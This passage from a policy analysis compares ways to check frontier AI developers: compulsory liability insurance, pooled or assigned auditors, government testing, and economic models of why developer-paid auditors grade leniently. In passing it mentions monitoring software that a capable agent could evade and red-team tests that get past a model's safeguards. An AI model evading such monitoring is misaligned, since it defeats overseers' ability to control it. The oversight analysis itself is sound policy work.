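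Most of the laws Shavell examined don't require a party with enough assets of its own to buy insurance. The same rule for AI would exempt the largest developers, leaving them with no insurer to verify them. A mandate meant to produce verifiers would have to remove this exemption, and removing it would need a justification other than the developer's inability to pay.

Cristian Trout argues that AI companies neglect safety because they are racing for market share, because safety research that one company pays for also benefits its competitors, and because each company would like the others to protect the industry's reputation. He also thinks that young companies with optimistic founders underestimate unlikely disasters. If the developer in the example believed its chance of a loss was 1 percent, it would value the safeguard at only $2.5 million and reject it. An insurer that knew the true probability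 could still offer the $20 million discount, and the developer would adopt the safeguard without changing its mind about the danger.

For that to happen, the insurer has to know more about the risk than the developer does, or at least be less biased. Trout (2025) acknowledges in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that nearly all the relevant expertise is inside the AI industry, so it is more plausible that the insurer would be less biased.

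### Duties for risks that the premium leaves out

An insurer has little financial reason to worry about losses far larger than its capital, because it would be bankrupt whether the loss was ten times its capital or a hundred. Weil concedes that for such extreme and unlikely disasters, an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones. The government would also keep direct oversight of the dangers that premiums do not reflect.

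Disclosure is the simpler of the two duties. Insurers already file their rates and policy forms with state regulators, as Weil notes, so an AI insurer could file its assessment too. If the assessment were public, other specialists could check it for mistakes, and an insurer that had ignored an obvious danger would risk embarrassment before an accident happened. But the assessment would contain the developer's secrets, and Weil does not say how much of it the public would see.

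Liability for false assessments raises a harder problem, because Weil does not define "false." If an insurer wrote that a model had passed a test it had failed, a court could easily establish that the statement was false. But if the insurer put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in 10,000 and the catastrophe happened, the estimate might still have been reasonable. The victims would have to show that the insurer did not believe its own figure or had no good basis for it. The catastrophe might also have already bankrupted the insurer they were suing.

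A regulator could avoid the second difficulty by fining insurers for poor assessments before anything went wrong, but it would then need staff who could tell a poor assessment from a good one. Public oversight of extreme risks needs such staff too. The claim that government can manage without AI expertise therefore applies only to the part of the risk that insurers can pay for.

### Pricing without a record of losses

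Weil argues, against sceptics, that insurers can price a catastrophe that has never happened. An insurer doesn't need to know the exact probability, only a price at which it is willing to offer cover, and it can set this price high when evidence is thin. Insurers covered satellite launches before they had any history of satellite losses, nuclear reactors before any of those reactors had melted down, and cyberattacks while the data was still coming in. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and underwriters at Lloyd's of London back policies against chatbot errors.

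These precedents show that insurers will sometimes cover an unfamiliar risk, but they are weaker evidence that insurers will sell enough cover. According to Trout, nobody would insure early nuclear plants until the government intervened, and cyber insurers began by selling limited policies with many exclusions and expanded them slowly. Starting small lets an insurer learn from small claims, but Weil's plan would require it to offer large amounts of cover from the beginning.

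A premium can also be high enough to protect the insurer without rewarding careful customers. According to Trout's summary, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) object in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in a way that encourages companies to reduce the risk. If two developers run the same number of agents and an insurer cannot tell which has better safeguards, it will charge them the same.

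Trout replies that insurers don't have to wait for accidents to learn how an AI system fails, because they can cheaply attack a working one, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor. Trout also argues that a crude price is still useful. If the premium depends only on how many agents a developer runs and what they do, a developer that doubles its operations will pay about twice as much and may expand more slowly. This is a reasonable defence of insurance as a way to slow the industry. But it is a weaker claim than Weil's, because an insurer that can't distinguish careful developers from careless ones is not doing a verifier's job. Such an insurer could still require every customer to adopt certain safeguards, as cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication, and check for those.

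### Keeping up with the technology

AI models change within months, so an insurer's assessment could soon be out of date. Weil answers that commercial policies normally last only a year and already adjust to changes in the customer's business. In workers' compensation, for example, which covers employees' injuries and illnesses, the insurer estimates the premium from the expected payroll and corrects it at the end of the year.

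The comparison fits the contract better than it fits the assessment. An insurer can find a payroll figure in a company's accounts, but it has to run tests to discover whether a model has learned to break into banks. Two of the three triggers for a fresh assessment, a new training run and a release of weights, should work because they are easy to notice. The third, abilities beyond those already evaluated, works only if someone is looking for them.

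Trout considers the pace of change a more serious problem than the missing data. Insurers could know much less than developers about the latest systems, and last year's losses may be little help in predicting next year's. He points out that cyber insurers used to rely on long annual questionnaires and now continuously scan their customers' computer systems for weaknesses. AI insurers would need similar access to developers' systems. A mandate could help them get it, because a developer that no insurer would cover could not legally operate.

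That would give insurers considerable power over when a developer trains or releases a model. A developer ready to start a training run in March might have to wait until its insurer finished an assessment in May. Weil accepts that premiums might force a company to slow down or change direction, and thinks the system would be working properly if the company's plans were not worth the risk. A delay would be harder to defend if it happened only because the insurer was short of staff.

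### A narrower mandate

Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, could benefit if developers had to buy insurance. He says he completed his research before joining and that the company did not fund it. His preferred scheme would give the largest policies to a new specialised insurer, so it does not obviously favour his employer.

Trout thinks a badly designed mandate would achieve almost nothing. His example applies to many AI developers and the businesses that use their models, covers all sorts of harm, and requires policies of around $100 million. Insurers would compete to sell these policies, exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed it, and learn about the risk mostly by waiting for claims. The largest companies would use *pure captives*, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Google and Microsoft already have captives. A captive is a poor check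 on its parent because its losses are the parent's losses, and no outsider's money is at stake.

His better version would apply only to the few frontier developers and to named catastrophic risks. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer that was not its captive. The policy would have to cover failures of critical infrastructure and harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which insurers usually exclude.

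A developer probably can't buy such a policy yet. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few would offer up to several hundred million dollars of cover, for a yearly premium of about 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit, and that cover would become unavailable well before $2 billion. A typical cyber policy costs between 0.05 and 0.5 percent of its limit. The $50 million premium for $500 million of cover in the worked example is therefore very expensive by ordinary standards, but it is within Trout's range, at the top.

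To fill the gap, he wants developers to form a *mutual*, an insurer that its policyholders own. Developers would pay for each other's accidents, so they would have a reason to watch each other. They could also lend engineers to the mutual, which would help make up for its weaker expertise. If developers refused to cooperate, the government could make insurance companies provide cover through a joint pool, probably at a higher price.

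Weil relies on competition between insurers to produce accurate prices, while Trout would prefer a single specialised insurer, partly because competing insurers might charge too little to win customers. If that insurer were a mutual, it would be less independent because the companies it inspects would own it. Trout responds that no single developer would control its board. That would protect the mutual from one member's demands, but not from a preference they all shared, such as keeping an embarrassing weakness secret.

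Trout and Weil also differ on how much the government must compel developers to insure. In his more recent article, Trout wants the government to encourage a voluntary mutual first and to mandate insurance only if that fails. Weil doubts that developers will volunteer, because they have little reason to pay for protection against damages that would bankrupt them anyway. Shavell's theory supports Weil's doubt, although a developer might still join a mutual to stop a competitor's accident from ruining the industry's reputation.

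*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, makes a more general argument for insurers. It describes how, in 1896, fire insurers founded the body that writes many American fire safety codes. The codes have no legal force until a state or local government adopts them, but nearly all governments do, partly because insurers press them to. If AI insurance developed similarly, its standards might eventually apply to companies that aren't required to buy insurance.

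### The insurer's dependence on liability law

An insurer has to pay only what its customer legally owes. If a court would not hold a developer responsible for an accident, the insurer pays only legal fees and has no reason to charge for the danger. It may save more by hiring good lawyers than by demanding better safeguards.

American courts have decided few relevant cases. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that it is still unclear how careful AI companies have to be and who pays when an agent causes damage, since both the developer and the customer influence what the agent does. An insurer setting a premium would have to guess both how dangerous the model is and how judges will answer these questions.

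Trout would prefer *strict liability*, under which a developer pays for the harm its system causes even if it took reasonable care. Under the more common rule of negligence, the victim has to prove carelessness, and courts tend to compare a company with the rest of its industry. An insurer that covered the whole industry might prefer to keep industry standards low, because higher standards would make more of its customers negligent. Under strict liability, the insurer would pay for accidents whether or not its customers were negligent, so it would gain from preventing them.

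The liability rule also affects whether developers want insurance. In Shavell's basic model, companies do not buy insurance under a negligence rule, because they can avoid liability by taking proper care. They might want it if they were unsure what a court would consider proper care, as AI developers are now.

### Prospects for a mandate

Weil argues that Congress could add an insurance requirement by amending the FRONTIER Act, which already provides for licensed verifiers and has bipartisan support. Drivers, contractors and nuclear operators have to show that they can pay for harm they cause, so the idea is familiar. He also thinks an industry able to raise so much money for computing can afford the premiums.

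Besides requiring insurance, the amendment would have to remove or narrow the bill's near-complete immunity for verifiers, which conflicts with Weil's plan to make insurers liable for false assessments. Supporters of the present bill may not back a version that exposes verifiers to lawsuits and gives developers a large new expense. The bill also has little time left, since it lapses in January.

The president is another obstacle. In September, Trump said existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies, suggesting he would not sign new AI rules, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). But his administration is friendlier to liability. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks support holding developers financially responsible under existing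 law. An insurance mandate would still be a new rule, but its supporters could present it as a way to ensure developers can pay what existing law requires.

No bill requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance has come to light in Congress or the state legislatures, although one could have escaped notice among the many state proposals on AI. The position in other countries is less clear. Several American proposals would, however, expand the liability that such insurance would cover:

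- Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports. It is unclear whether the draft also deals with insurance.
- Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, would allow claims against developers for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty. The summary in Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) mentions no duty to insure in its account of these claims.
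- A model bill from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, including any that kill at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of property damage. The provisions listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) do not include compulsory insurance.

Strict liability without compulsory insurance would not solve the judgment-proof problem. A start-up with $100 million could lose only $100 million, even if it owed victims $5 billion. The Future of Life Institute proposes to reduce the problem by making every developer in a model's chain of development liable for the full amount, so that victims could pursue the richest one. That would help when a small company had built on a large company's model, but not when it had trained its own.

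SB 3444, an Illinois bill introduced in February 2026, would protect frontier developers from civil liability for some catastrophic harm, including events that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). Developers would have to meet safety and transparency requirements to qualify. If the bill became law, insurers would have much less reason to charge a qualifying developer for the risk of such an event or to inspect its safeguards against one.

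## The case for auditors whom developers neither choose nor pay

A third design keeps the specialist auditors but stops developers from choosing or paying them. A reform could remove only one of these powers, and removing the choice of auditor probably matters more. A developer that chooses its auditor can send the work to the most lenient firm even if someone else pays, whereas a developer that pays a fixed fee to an auditor chosen by a regulator has no obvious way to reward leniency.

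The proposals fall into four groups:

| Arrangement | Source of the money | Who chooses the auditor | Who sets the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common fund | Developers, government or both | The fund, or the developer if the rules allow it | The fund |
| Assigned auditors | The developer, at a fixed fee, or a fund | A regulator or a lottery | The regulator |
| Government testing | Taxpayers and industry fees | The government, which can also do the work itself | The government |
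| Stricter professional rules | The developer | The developer | The developer and the auditor, within standard terms |

### A common fund

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a shared pool of money, Jefferson Public Radio reports. Anthropic agrees, at least for the long term. In September 2026 it hired Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, to evaluate its models from inside the company. Anthropic said it would pay Faculty directly because the work was urgent, but that eventually "funding should come from pooled or government sources," according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

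The money could come from a levy. Suppose five developers together spend $100 billion a year on computing, and a law requires them to pay 0.1 percent of that, or $100 million, into an audit fund. The fund's board hires auditing firms and tells them what to examine, and the firms report to the board. A developer's levy does not depend on whether its report is good or bad.

Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could pay for a much larger auditing industry. The UK AI Security Institute, one of the biggest testing bodies, receives £66 million a year by their figures. Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in its arrangement with Accenture, an average of at least $200 million a year, so developers can evidently afford such a levy.

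The harder problem is control of the fund. If each developer picked its own auditor and sent the bill to the fund, it could still shop for a lenient one. If the fund's board picked the auditors, developers would have a reason to want friendly people on it, who might avoid any firm that had embarrassed a contributor. A fund that relies on voluntary contributions could also lose its income after a harsh report. Legislators could set the levy for several years at a time and keep developers off the committee that selects auditors. But developers could still lobby the legislature to cut the levy.

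Koivula and Tlaie (2025) describe an encouraging precedent in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865 and killed one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the first TÜV, a name German inspection bodies still use. However, a boiler explosion could wreck the owner's factory, so owners had good reason to want strict inspectors. Because the association also insured the boilers, it is at least as good a precedent for Weil's plan as for a common fund.

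Donations already let some evaluators work without charging fees, but they also raise suspicion. METR planned to use its own funding for its work inside Anthropic, but David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. A compulsory levy would avoid some of this dispute because contributors would have to pay, so their motives for giving would not be in question.

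### Assigned auditors

A regulator could keep a list of qualified firms and assign one to each developer, much as researchers tried with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. The developer would pay a fixed fee into an account the regulator controls, and the firm would report to the regulator. Because the developer wouldn't choose its auditor, it couldn't offer the firm more work next year in return for a more lenient report.

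In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, expects verifiers chosen by developers to do the minimum the government requires and to compete on speed and cost. He compares them to the credit rating agencies before 2008. Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from choosing lenient ones, but Scholl thinks it would also undermine one of the main arguments for licensing private verifiers, because it would end the competition that is supposed to make them develop better ways of measuring safety.

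He is right that a plain lottery gives audit firms no financial reason to do better work. If four firms share eight audits a year and make a profit of $2.5 million on each, every firm can expect two audits and $5 million, however good its work is. A firm that spent $1 million on better tests would earn $1 million less.

But the regulator could recheck a sample of each firm's findings and give the most accurate firm two tickets in the next lottery, while the other three get one each. The most accurate firm could then expect 3.2 audits and a profit of $8 million, while each of the others could expect 1.6 audits and $4 million. Spending $1 million on better tests would now be profitable if it raised a firm's chance of coming first by more than 25 percentage points. The firms would compete on accuracy, but not on price or on pleasing developers. Anthropic's policy proposal, which combines ratings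 of evaluators with assignment, seems to have a similar aim.

Such a scheme works only where the regulator can measure accuracy. The regulator can repeat a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests. It can also have a developer's engineers plant a flaw in a monitoring system, then check which auditors find it. It is much harder to score an auditor's judgment that a whole safety plan is adequate, because even a bad plan may go years without an accident. The regulator could compare that judgment with a second opinion from its own experts, but auditors would then earn more by agreeing with those experts than by trying a method the experts distrust. Rewards for accuracy therefore answer Scholl's objection for repeatable tests, but only partly for broader judgments.

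Innovation can also come from sources other than firms competing for audits. Donors and governments already pay METR and the UK AI Security Institute to research evaluation, and they could continue to do so under a lottery.

The small number of specialists is a more practical difficulty. Brundage and colleagues estimate that dedicated safety evaluators probably number only a few hundred worldwide, and the organisations they work for specialise. SecureBio, for example, assesses biological risks, so a lottery might send its biologists to inspect a company's network security. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, suggest appointing audit firms from a pool according to their expertise. That would match auditors to audits better than a lottery, but somebody would have discretion over the appointments, and developers would try to influence that person.

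### Whether an assigned auditor would know enough

An auditor that returns to the same company every year learns where it keeps its records and which employees to ask, so it may notice missing data that a newcomer might miss. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a more complete set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps in the data.

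An imposed auditor may also get less cooperation. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations are more likely to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only to meet a legal requirement. Assessors then find it harder to persuade a company to make deeper changes. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a developer's decisions. Managers might pay more attention to an auditor they had picked themselves.

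A regulator could deal with much of this by appointing each auditor for a single term of, say, four years. The auditor would have time to learn about the company but no prospect of reappointment, and it could work alongside its successor for the last few months. A legal right to see documents and interview staff would replace some of the goodwill. Auditors in long relationships can also become too friendly with the people they check, and Brundage and colleagues recommend safeguards against that kind of bias.

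Secrecy may be harder to deal with. Developers worry that evaluators will take trade secrets to competitors. According to a Reuters report in the Indian Express, one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. If that rule applied to whole firms, a regulator with three qualified cybersecurity firms could cover only three developers at a time. The rule would do less damage if it applied only to individuals. Companies negotiating a merger already use *clean teams*, small groups that can see confidential information but stay out of decisions where it would create a conflict of interest.

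### Testing by government

Governments could also do the testing themselves, or share it with private firms. Stein and colleagues looked at nine auditing systems, mainly in American industries, to find out when public bodies take a large part. They identified four conditions that make an audit critical:

- the auditor has to see sensitive information
- verifying the company's claims is expensive
- the risk is uncertain
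- a failure could seriously harm outsiders

Public bodies did more of the auditing where these conditions were strong. In aviation, they help develop the audit, collect evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only check the auditors. Cybersecurity at nuclear plants is in between. The plants' own staff help collect evidence, but Stein and colleagues found that public bodies judge it.

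For advanced AI, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical model evaluations, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Private firms, under public supervision, could examine a company's governance and security and run tests that need only ordinary user access. Taxes and industry fees would cover the cost.

The study is better evidence of what governments do than of what they should do. Stein and colleagues did not measure whether any of the nine systems worked well, and they acknowledge that they cannot show what caused the pattern. They also say it is unclear how critical advanced AI is by their measures. Their criteria are still useful for dividing the work between public and private auditors. For instance, a government may not want several private firms to hold the results of a test that reveals how to get past a model's safeguards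 against biological weapons.

Staffing would be difficult. Stein and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union could need hundreds of public employees for AI auditing. Brundage and colleagues think about that many people now specialise in this work worldwide. The United States would therefore have to train most of its auditors or hire them away from existing evaluators, while competing with AI companies' salaries. Supporters can reply that private auditors face the same shortage, and that the British institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff. A government could also run only the most sensitive tests itself.

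Public testers also depend on politicians. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that until October 2026 the Trump administration blocked American labs from giving the UK AI Security Institute early access to their models. Although the institute didn't need the developers' money, it still needed a foreign government's permission. A law guaranteeing access would leave private auditors less exposed to this kind of interference, though a government that disliked their findings could still try to change the law.

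### Stricter rules for auditors whom developers pay

The remaining option is the easiest to introduce because developers would still choose and pay their auditors, with rules to limit the resulting conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues propose that an auditor's pay should never depend on its findings and that lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit. Staff would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. Public registers would list auditors' financial ties, and standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop for favourable terms.

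Brundage and colleagues would also limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client. In other fields the usual threshold is 10 or 15 percent of annual fees. A 15 percent limit requires an auditor to have at least seven clients, and a 10 percent limit requires at least ten. Since only a handful of companies train frontier models, a specialist firm would have to audit nearly all of them or find other business, and they accept that the threshold for AI may need to be higher. Accenture could easily meet even the lower limit, because $200 million a year is a tiny part of its revenue. But its subsidiary Faculty might depend on Anthropic far more than Accenture does, and a limit on the whole group would not show that.

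Brundage and colleagues don't think such rules are enough, because an auditor may still believe that future work or access depends on a favourable report. In January 2026 they called for progress by the end of the year towards other ways of paying auditors. They list payment by insurers, by business customers in high-stakes sectors, from a fund that regulators administer, and through an industry levy. They don't recommend any of these yet, because there is little evidence on how well each works.

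The evaluators' letter of September 2026 also leaves room for developers to pay evaluators. The signatories object to evaluators that a frontier developer owns or governs, that do other significant business with one, or whose pay depends on their findings (AI Evaluator Forum, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, 2026). They want evaluators to be able to speak directly to a company's board, and would allow redactions only for a limited time and for specific reasons such as privacy or security. They also ask for funding that evaluators can count on after an unflattering report. A developer could promise this in a long contract that it can't cancel, but a common fund would provide it more reliably. The signatories include the head of Fathom, which promotes licensed verifiers, and a co-founder of the insurance start-up where Trout works, so people who favour different designs can accept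 these conditions.

Joe Bak-Coleman argues that the forum's standards are too weak. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes many of its member organisations as part of a network that grew on donations from the effective altruism movement and has close ties to the AI industry. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) lists gaps in AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations. He says its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his hypothetical example, a company offers an evaluator a job at four times his salary while he is still testing it. Bak-Coleman is an unsympathetic critic who dismisses predictions that AI will destroy humanity as "crank claims," but the gaps he describes matter whatever one thinks of those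 predictions. The forum could close most of them with stricter rules, but he argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with another problem, the evaluator's hope of future access.

Anthropic's arrangements show how this problem can persist even as terms improve. According to the Reuters report, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control in early October over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that on 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had access roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly.

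METR has the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is at that level while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. SecureBio may well be completely candid, but the company it is reviewing will then decide whether to raise its access level. If a regulator had assigned SecureBio and the law fixed its access, Anthropic would not make that decision.

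## How being hired by the developer leads to lenient grades

A verifier that gives a developer a failing grade may lose that developer's business for years. If it wrongly passes the developer, it risks its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit, but only if somebody finds out. When that is unlikely, leniency can easily be more profitable.

### Repeat business

Suppose a verifier makes a profit of $5 million a year from one developer, and each year there is an 80 percent chance that the developer stays for another year. The verifier can then expect $4 million from next year, $3.2 million from the year after, and so on, for a total of $20 million. It loses this expected profit if it gives the developer a failing grade and the developer leaves.

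Suppose a verifier that wrongly passes the developer has a 2 percent chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost it $500 million in lost clients and damages. The expected cost of leniency is then $10 million. If an honest grade would cost the verifier $20 million, it does better by being lenient. The two costs are equal at a 4 percent chance of exposure, and above that the verifier does better by being honest.

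In general, leniency pays when

*F* × *r* / (1 − *r*) > *q* × *L*

where *F* is the yearly profit from the client, *r* is the chance each year that the client stays, *q* is the chance that someone exposes a wrongly favourable report, and *L* is what the verifier then loses. Appointing a verifier for a single term reduces *r* to zero, and rechecking its work raises *q*. A verifier that charges no fee may still have something at stake on the left-hand side, because it can lose its access to the developer's models.

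The example assumes that a developer always leaves after failing an audit. If it left only half the time, honesty would cost the verifier $10 million, the same as leniency. But the example also assumes that the verifier has $500 million to lose. A specialist firm worth $50 million could not pay damages beyond that amount, so leniency would cost it less than honesty unless the chance of exposure was above 40 percent.

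DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, argued that an accounting firm's other clients help to keep it honest, so large firms should do better audits than small ones. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, explain her reasoning. Auditors compete for a new client by charging less than their costs in the first year. They expect to recover the loss later, when they know the client's books and can do the audit more cheaply. A hypothetical auditor might lose $4 million in the first year to earn $1 million in each later year that it keeps the client. With an 80 percent chance of keeping the client each year, it can expect to recover the $4 million. Competition has removed the excess profit, but the auditor still loses money if the client leaves early, so the client can put pressure on it.

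However, an auditor caught cheating for one client could lose all the others. DeAngelo called this future business a "collateral bond". If an auditor has *n* equally valuable clients and would lose them all if exposed, it gains from favouring one only if the chance of exposure is below 1 in *n*. That threshold is 4 percent with 25 clients and 20 percent with five. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, likewise treats spreading fee income over many clients as key to auditors' private incentives for quality.

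Simunic and Stein were not fully convinced by DeAngelo's argument. They noted that nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall significantly as they get to know a client, and that DeAngelo said little about why some clients might want a better audit than others.

The bond has another weakness when many clients fall short at once. Suppose all 25 clients deserve to fail, each is worth $20 million to the verifier, and each wrong pass carries a 5 percent chance of exposure. Wrongly passing just one client would cost the verifier more on average than failing it. But failing all 25 would cost $500 million, while passing them all would carry a 72 percent chance of losing that amount, an expected cost of $361 million, so the verifier would do better to pass everyone. AI developers could easily share a flaw, such as monitoring software that a capable agent can evade.

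### Shopping among honest verifiers

A developer can also get a lenient grade from honest verifiers. Suppose a developer's safeguards deserve a score half a point below the pass mark, and verifiers' errors have a standard deviation of one point. A single verifier would then pass the developer 31 percent of the time, because it would sometimes overrate the safeguards by at least half a point.

If the developer approaches three verifiers, each with a 69 percent chance of failing it, and their errors are independent, all three will fail it 33 percent of the time (0.69 × 0.69 × 0.69). The other 67 percent of the time, at least one passes it, and the developer can publish that report and discard the others.

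A pass is less informative when developers can try several verifiers and publish only the best result. Suppose half of all developers are half a point above the passing mark and half are half a point below it. If each developer uses one verifier, 69 percent of those that pass are above the mark. If each tries three and publishes the best result, the figure falls to 59 percent. A reader who doesn't know about the discarded reports will trust the grade too much, even though no verifier did anything wrong.

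Skreta and Veldkamp used this mechanism to explain why inflated credit ratings became a problem when they did. Bond issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, and for most of that time upgrades were more common than downgrades. In their model, each agency gives an unbiased forecast, but issuers can choose which forecast to use. As assets became more complex, the agencies' forecasts differed more, which gave issuers more opportunity to shop for a favorable one.

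Frontier AI is probably at least as hard to grade as a mortgage bond. Better measurement would help. If it halved the verifiers' typical error in the example, the developer would pass 16 percent of the time with one verifier and 40 percent with three. Shopping for a verifier would still more than double the developer's chances of passing, but those chances would start much lower.

The calculation also depends on the errors being independent. If all three verifiers ran the same tests, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and the developer would gain little by approaching the second and third. Supporters of licensed verifiers want a variety of methods, but that variety makes shopping around more rewarding. Identical methods also have a drawback, because a flaw in the shared test would mislead everyone.

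A developer could shop for a lenient auditor without commissioning three full audits. Before signing a contract, it could ask several firms how they would treat a known weakness, or study their published reports. The FRONTIER Act's rule that the government receives every finished report would not prevent this.

### Competition between verifiers

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, combine deliberate leniency and shopping in one model. A company wants to sell an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good investment never defaults, and a bad one sometimes does. A rating agency sets its fee, receives an imperfect signal of the investment's quality, and shows the company a proposed rating. The company pays only if it publishes the rating. No company wants to publish a bad rating, so the agency earns nothing by giving one.

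The model has two kinds of buyer. Trusting buyers take ratings at face value, perhaps because they manage other people's money and their pay hardly depends on the result. Sophisticated buyers understand the agency's incentives but can't see its signal. If a highly rated investment defaults, everyone learns whether the agency lied. If it did, buyers ignore its future ratings.

An agency in this model inflates its ratings whenever its fee is larger than the loss it expects from damage to its reputation. When more buyers are trusting, a good rating is worth more to the company being rated, which will pay a higher fee for it. The agency is therefore more likely to inflate ratings in a boom, when more buyers are trusting and fewer defaults expose inflated ratings. It is also more likely to do so when the company issues bonds often or in large amounts, because the agency has more to gain from pleasing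 it.

Bolton and colleagues find that a market with two honest rating agencies is less efficient than a market with one. When the two agencies disagree, the company publishes the good rating and hides the bad one. It can then set a high price that only trusting buyers will pay, which keeps out sophisticated buyers who would have bought at a lower price. With one honest agency, a company that gets a bad rating has no good one to publish instead.

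If the agencies lie, a second one adds nothing. Competition helps only when it replaces one dishonest agency with two honest ones, and the model gives no general reason to expect that. Competition reduces fees, so an agency earns less from each lie, but it also reduces future profits, so a good reputation is worth less. When Bolton and colleagues extended the model to two periods and calculated the value of a reputation from future profits, these two effects cancelled out exactly.

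If audits were compulsory, competition between auditors could more directly increase deliberate leniency, because a developer that failed could switch to another licensed firm. If only one firm were allowed to audit AI developers, the developer would have to return to it the next year, and the verifier in the repeat-business example would lose none of its $20 million by being honest. Having one firm would create other problems, such as high prices and little reason to improve.

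Bolton and colleagues also use the model to examine a 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the three main rating agencies, under which issuers pay before they see a rating. They conclude that this removes the reason to inflate ratings but does not stop issuers from shopping for better ones, because an issuer can still keep a bad rating private. To stop that, agencies would also have to disclose every rating an issuer commissions. Even then, an agency that gets the same fee whatever it reports has little reason to spend money on careful analysis, so somebody would have to supervise its methods.

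Like Apollo's ban on fees that depend on the result, payment in advance also leaves the client free to go elsewhere next year.

The model fits AI imperfectly. Bolton and colleagues assume that a default reveals for certain whether the agency lied, which they admit is somewhat extreme. After an AI accident, it might be impossible to tell whether the verifier ignored the danger or honestly missed it, which would make reputation a weaker check than in the model. But when their own money is at stake, few customers of AI developers are as passive as the model's trusting buyers. A bank buying an AI system can run its own tests, though a small business or a legislator is more likely to rely on the certificate.

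### Unconscious bias

Verifiers can also be lenient without lying or being unlucky. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, Max Bazerman and his co-authors point out that auditors are supposed to represent other people, yet the organisations they audit hire, pay and sometimes fire them. The accounting profession's code requires members to be objective, but Bazerman and his co-authors doubt that good intentions are enough, because they think auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

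Suppose a verifier gets past a model's safeguards in three attempts out of 100. The developer's engineers say two of the attempts were unrealistic and they are already fixing the flaw exposed by the third. The verifier has worked with these engineers for months and knows they are competent, so it accepts the explanation. It might have asked for more evidence if it had been working for the developer's insurer. An audit involves dozens of such judgments, and a slight preference for the client's view in each of them could change the result without any single decision looking unreasonable.

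The shopping example shows how much a slight preference for the developer can matter. If each verifier unconsciously added a quarter of a point to the developer's score, the developer's chance of passing would rise from 31 to 40 percent with one verifier and from 67 to 79 percent with three.

Penalties for lying do little about this problem. A biased verifier believes its own report, so it thinks there is nothing to expose and behaves as if *q* were close to zero. It may help more to change who the verifier works for, or to have a second team judge the same evidence without knowing the first team's conclusions. Embedded evaluators are especially prone to this bias because they work alongside a company's staff for months.

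"Impossible" is probably too strong, though, since METR has published criticism of Anthropic while depending on it for access. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) treat their experiment in Gujarat partly as a test of whether such ties can survive a change in incentives, and the auditors reported more truthfully after the change. But those auditors were measuring pollution, and some had apparently been reporting measurements they never took, which is easier to prevent than sympathy for a client.

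### Rewarding verifiers for catching violations

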